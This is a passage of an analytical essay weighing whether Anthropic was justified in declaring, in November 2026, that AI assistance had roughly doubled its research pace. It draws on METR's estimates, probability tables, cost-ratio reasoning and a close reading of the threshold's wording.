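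The calculation also starts from a flat prior on the logarithmic scale, as if the reviewer had no idea beforehand how fast progress would be. Someone who had expected a pace of about 1.4 times the old one, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in the logarithm, would put the probability of a doubling at 19% instead of 40%. They would declare a doubling only if missing a real one were more than about 4 times as bad as declaring one falsely.

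The cost ratio at Anthropic is very probably above 1.5, because the precautions that follow from a declaration would be useful even if the true pace were 1.8 times the earlier one, and a miss would leave Anthropic without them while its models were improving unusually fast. On METR's main estimate, Anthropic therefore had enough evidence to declare on November 5 without any forecast, though that estimate is the weak point of the argument.

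### The choice of models and baseline

METR's interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices of which models to include and how to analyse them, and those choices matter more. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions about how difficult tasks are and how that difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

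The next table shows the same probability calculation for several of these estimates, with the simplifying assumption that each has the same upward uncertainty as METR's main estimate.

| Analysis | Estimated pace | Probability of at least 2 | Declare if the cost ratio is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's lowest alternative | 1.1 | 0.1% | About 800 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 | 4% | 27 |
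| A jump at Mythos, then a new slope (dprkay) | 1.63 | 15% | 5.6 |
| Before the latest internal models | 1.7 | 21% | 3.9 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 | 40% | 1.5 |
| METR's highest alternative | 2.9 | 97% | 0.03 |

A developer with a cost ratio of 9 declares that the level has been reached in the last four rows but not in the first two. More precise benchmark scores would not settle this, because the rows differ in their assumptions.

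METR offered two explanations for the drop to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. The benchmarks may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case including the competitors' scores could distort the comparison. Only the first explanation counts against a doubling, so 1.4 deserves some weight but shouldn't replace the main estimate.

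A reviewer can take a weighted average of the analyses. With half the weight on METR's main analysis, a quarter on the one with all developers and a quarter on dprkay's, the probability is 25%, which is enough to declare at a cost ratio above 3. Other weights would be just as defensible, so the reviewer should publish the ones it uses.

The choice of baseline is a separate problem. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR compared the pace with that of roughly the 19 months up to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic, and a slow baseline makes any later pace look faster. The threshold instead uses two baselines that leave out AI's help, the pace Anthropic would expect now without it and the fastest pace Anthropic has sustained without it.

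If Anthropic's fastest sustained pace without AI's help was 15% above the average for METR's baseline period, doubling that pace would mean reaching 2.3 times the average, and the probability of a doubling falls from 40% to about 17%.

The comparison with what Anthropic would expect without AI can be more demanding still, because some of the acceleration had other causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. If the overall pace is $A$ times the old one and AI is responsible for a share $s$ of the increase, the pace without AI would have been $1+(1-s)(A-1)$, and the ratio that matters is

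$$\frac{A}{1+(1-s)(A-1)}=\frac{1.9}{1+0.2\times0.9}\approx1.6.$$

For that ratio to reach 2, the overall pace would have to be about 2.7 times the old pace. On METR's main estimate, the probability of this is about 4%, which is too low to justify a declaration even at a cost ratio of 9.

This reading may be too strict. It assumes that without AI the old pace would have continued and the other improvements would have added to it, but research may have been getting harder, in which case the pace would have slowed without AI. The rest of the threshold is also looser, since AI only has to be a plausible cause of a *substantial part* of the doubling. That condition would be odd if Anthropic had already excluded every other cause from the comparison. The two clauses fit together better if the expected pace means what the company would have forecast from ordinary growth in staff and computing power.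 Anthropic could remove the ambiguity by publishing its baseline in index points a year.

### "Observe"

The words "observe", "plausible" and "expect" in the threshold each demand different evidence.

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only its public version, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had found that the pace had roughly doubled and thought AI was responsible for most of the remaining acceleration, and Cotra considered that enough to meet the threshold.

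Cotra also checked whether the size of the effect made sense, estimating that sustaining a doubled pace would by now require speeding up researchers roughly 10 times. In informal polls, staff had reported an average speed-up of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close to the estimate.

Employees answered the polls with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the results as very loose evidence. Cotra's earlier formula turns a 12-fold speed-up of researchers into an overall pace of 2.2 times the old one. If people overstated their speed-up by a factor of two, the same formula gives 1.7. Past self-reports have been wrong by enough to change whether the result meets the threshold of doubling.

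Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if "about twice" counts as twice and METR's baseline is close to Anthropic's. It is less secure if Anthropic has to observe a sustained doubling. dprkay suspects that the pace is now about double but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. If so, a straight line fitted to the whole year would average the two rates, and only later models could show whether the recent pace had lasted.

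Anthropic itself did not say that it had observed a doubling. In the November 10 filing, it based its determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", which it contrasted with what it had observed from current models.

### "Plausible"

To satisfy this clause, Anthropic needs a credible case, but not proof, that AI caused a substantial part of the acceleration.

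There is a good deal of evidence that AI sped up the work at Anthropic. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Lorica notes that METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation, did not explain the acceleration.

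Other explanations remain possible. A different researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. dprkay points to another, whose favoured explanation appears in the published version only as "[redacted non-AI factor]". Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share, and METR called its own figure of 80% substantially uncertain.

The timing also complicates the case for 80%. In August, Anthropic was fairly confident that AI had *not* caused the 2025 speed-up, though it believed that AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. METR also thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025. AI was therefore probably not the main reason the trend sped up, so that case depends on AI having since become the main cause of the faster pace. That could well have happened, but the slope of the index would look the same either way. METR's reasons for believing it happened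 are redacted.

This fits nostalgebraist's suspicion that Anthropic was only repeating OpenAI's earlier speed-up, which nobody attributed to coding agents. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. One possible answer is that the gains from large-scale reasoning training have started to fade at Anthropic and gains from AI assistance have replaced them, but outsiders can't test that with the public scores.

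Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI, whose models are not far behind. According to OpenAI's own report on research acceleration, its researchers' use of coding tools and tokens has risen by about 900% since July, but the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled off. This is a fair reason to lower the 80% somewhat, but it is weak evidence about the pace of progress, since researchers short of computing power might run the same number of experiments and choose them better.

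Despite these doubts, AI could still plausibly account for a substantial part of the acceleration. The clause would arguably hold even if AI's share were 40% instead of 80%. The doubts matter much more for the strict comparison with the pace expected without AI, because a 40% share would lower the ratio from 1.6 to about 1.2.

The threshold also requires that the trend, if it continues, seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. Mowshowitz again regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

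### "Expect"

Anthropic argues in the filing for using expectations because much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Researchers have to do the work, train a model and test it before an improvement appears in the index. By the time results from several models establish a steeper slope, the company may have been working at the faster pace for months.

In the first filing, on October 26, the company warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had already happened. A developer that knows it has recognised an acceleration late before has a good reason to act on a forecast.

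Even a modest forecast increase can change the decision. Suppose Anthropic expected the pace to rise from 1.9 to 2.2 times the old one over the following months, and the forecast's uncertainty added a standard deviation of 0.15 in the logarithm to the uncertainty in METR's estimate. The probability that the pace would then be at least double rises from 40% to about 65%. Under the strict reading of the baseline, which requires the pace to reach about 2.7 times the old one, the probability rises from 4% to about 22%. A developer that considers a missed declaration nine times as bad as a false one would declare under both readings, but would declare under only one if it used the observed data alone.

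These figures are invented because Anthropic has not published its own. Zinner points out that the filing does not specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts for future models but could not publish them, so outsiders can't dispute them as they could METR's choice of models and its baseline.

The declaration was also easy to misread alongside the previous day's system card, in which Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the card concerned one model, which did not seem close to replacing the research staff, and the filing concerned the company's rate of progress. Anthropic had drawn a similar distinction on November 2. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the company told TechCrunch that future models might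 soon reach the threshold but current ones had not. But the November 10 filing dropped the sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as over the threshold, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the change on the company's website.

Declaring was the better decision for a response that was mostly monitoring, security work and review. The evidence would have been much weaker support for a halt to development. If a mistaken halt is three times as harmful as a failure to halt when needed, the cut-off is 75%, and only METR's highest alternative analysis exceeds that. Anthropic said it was still assessing the data and the implications, and promised further reports. A forecast of the index for its next two or three models, with dates and a range, would let outsiders check whether the expected doubling occurs.
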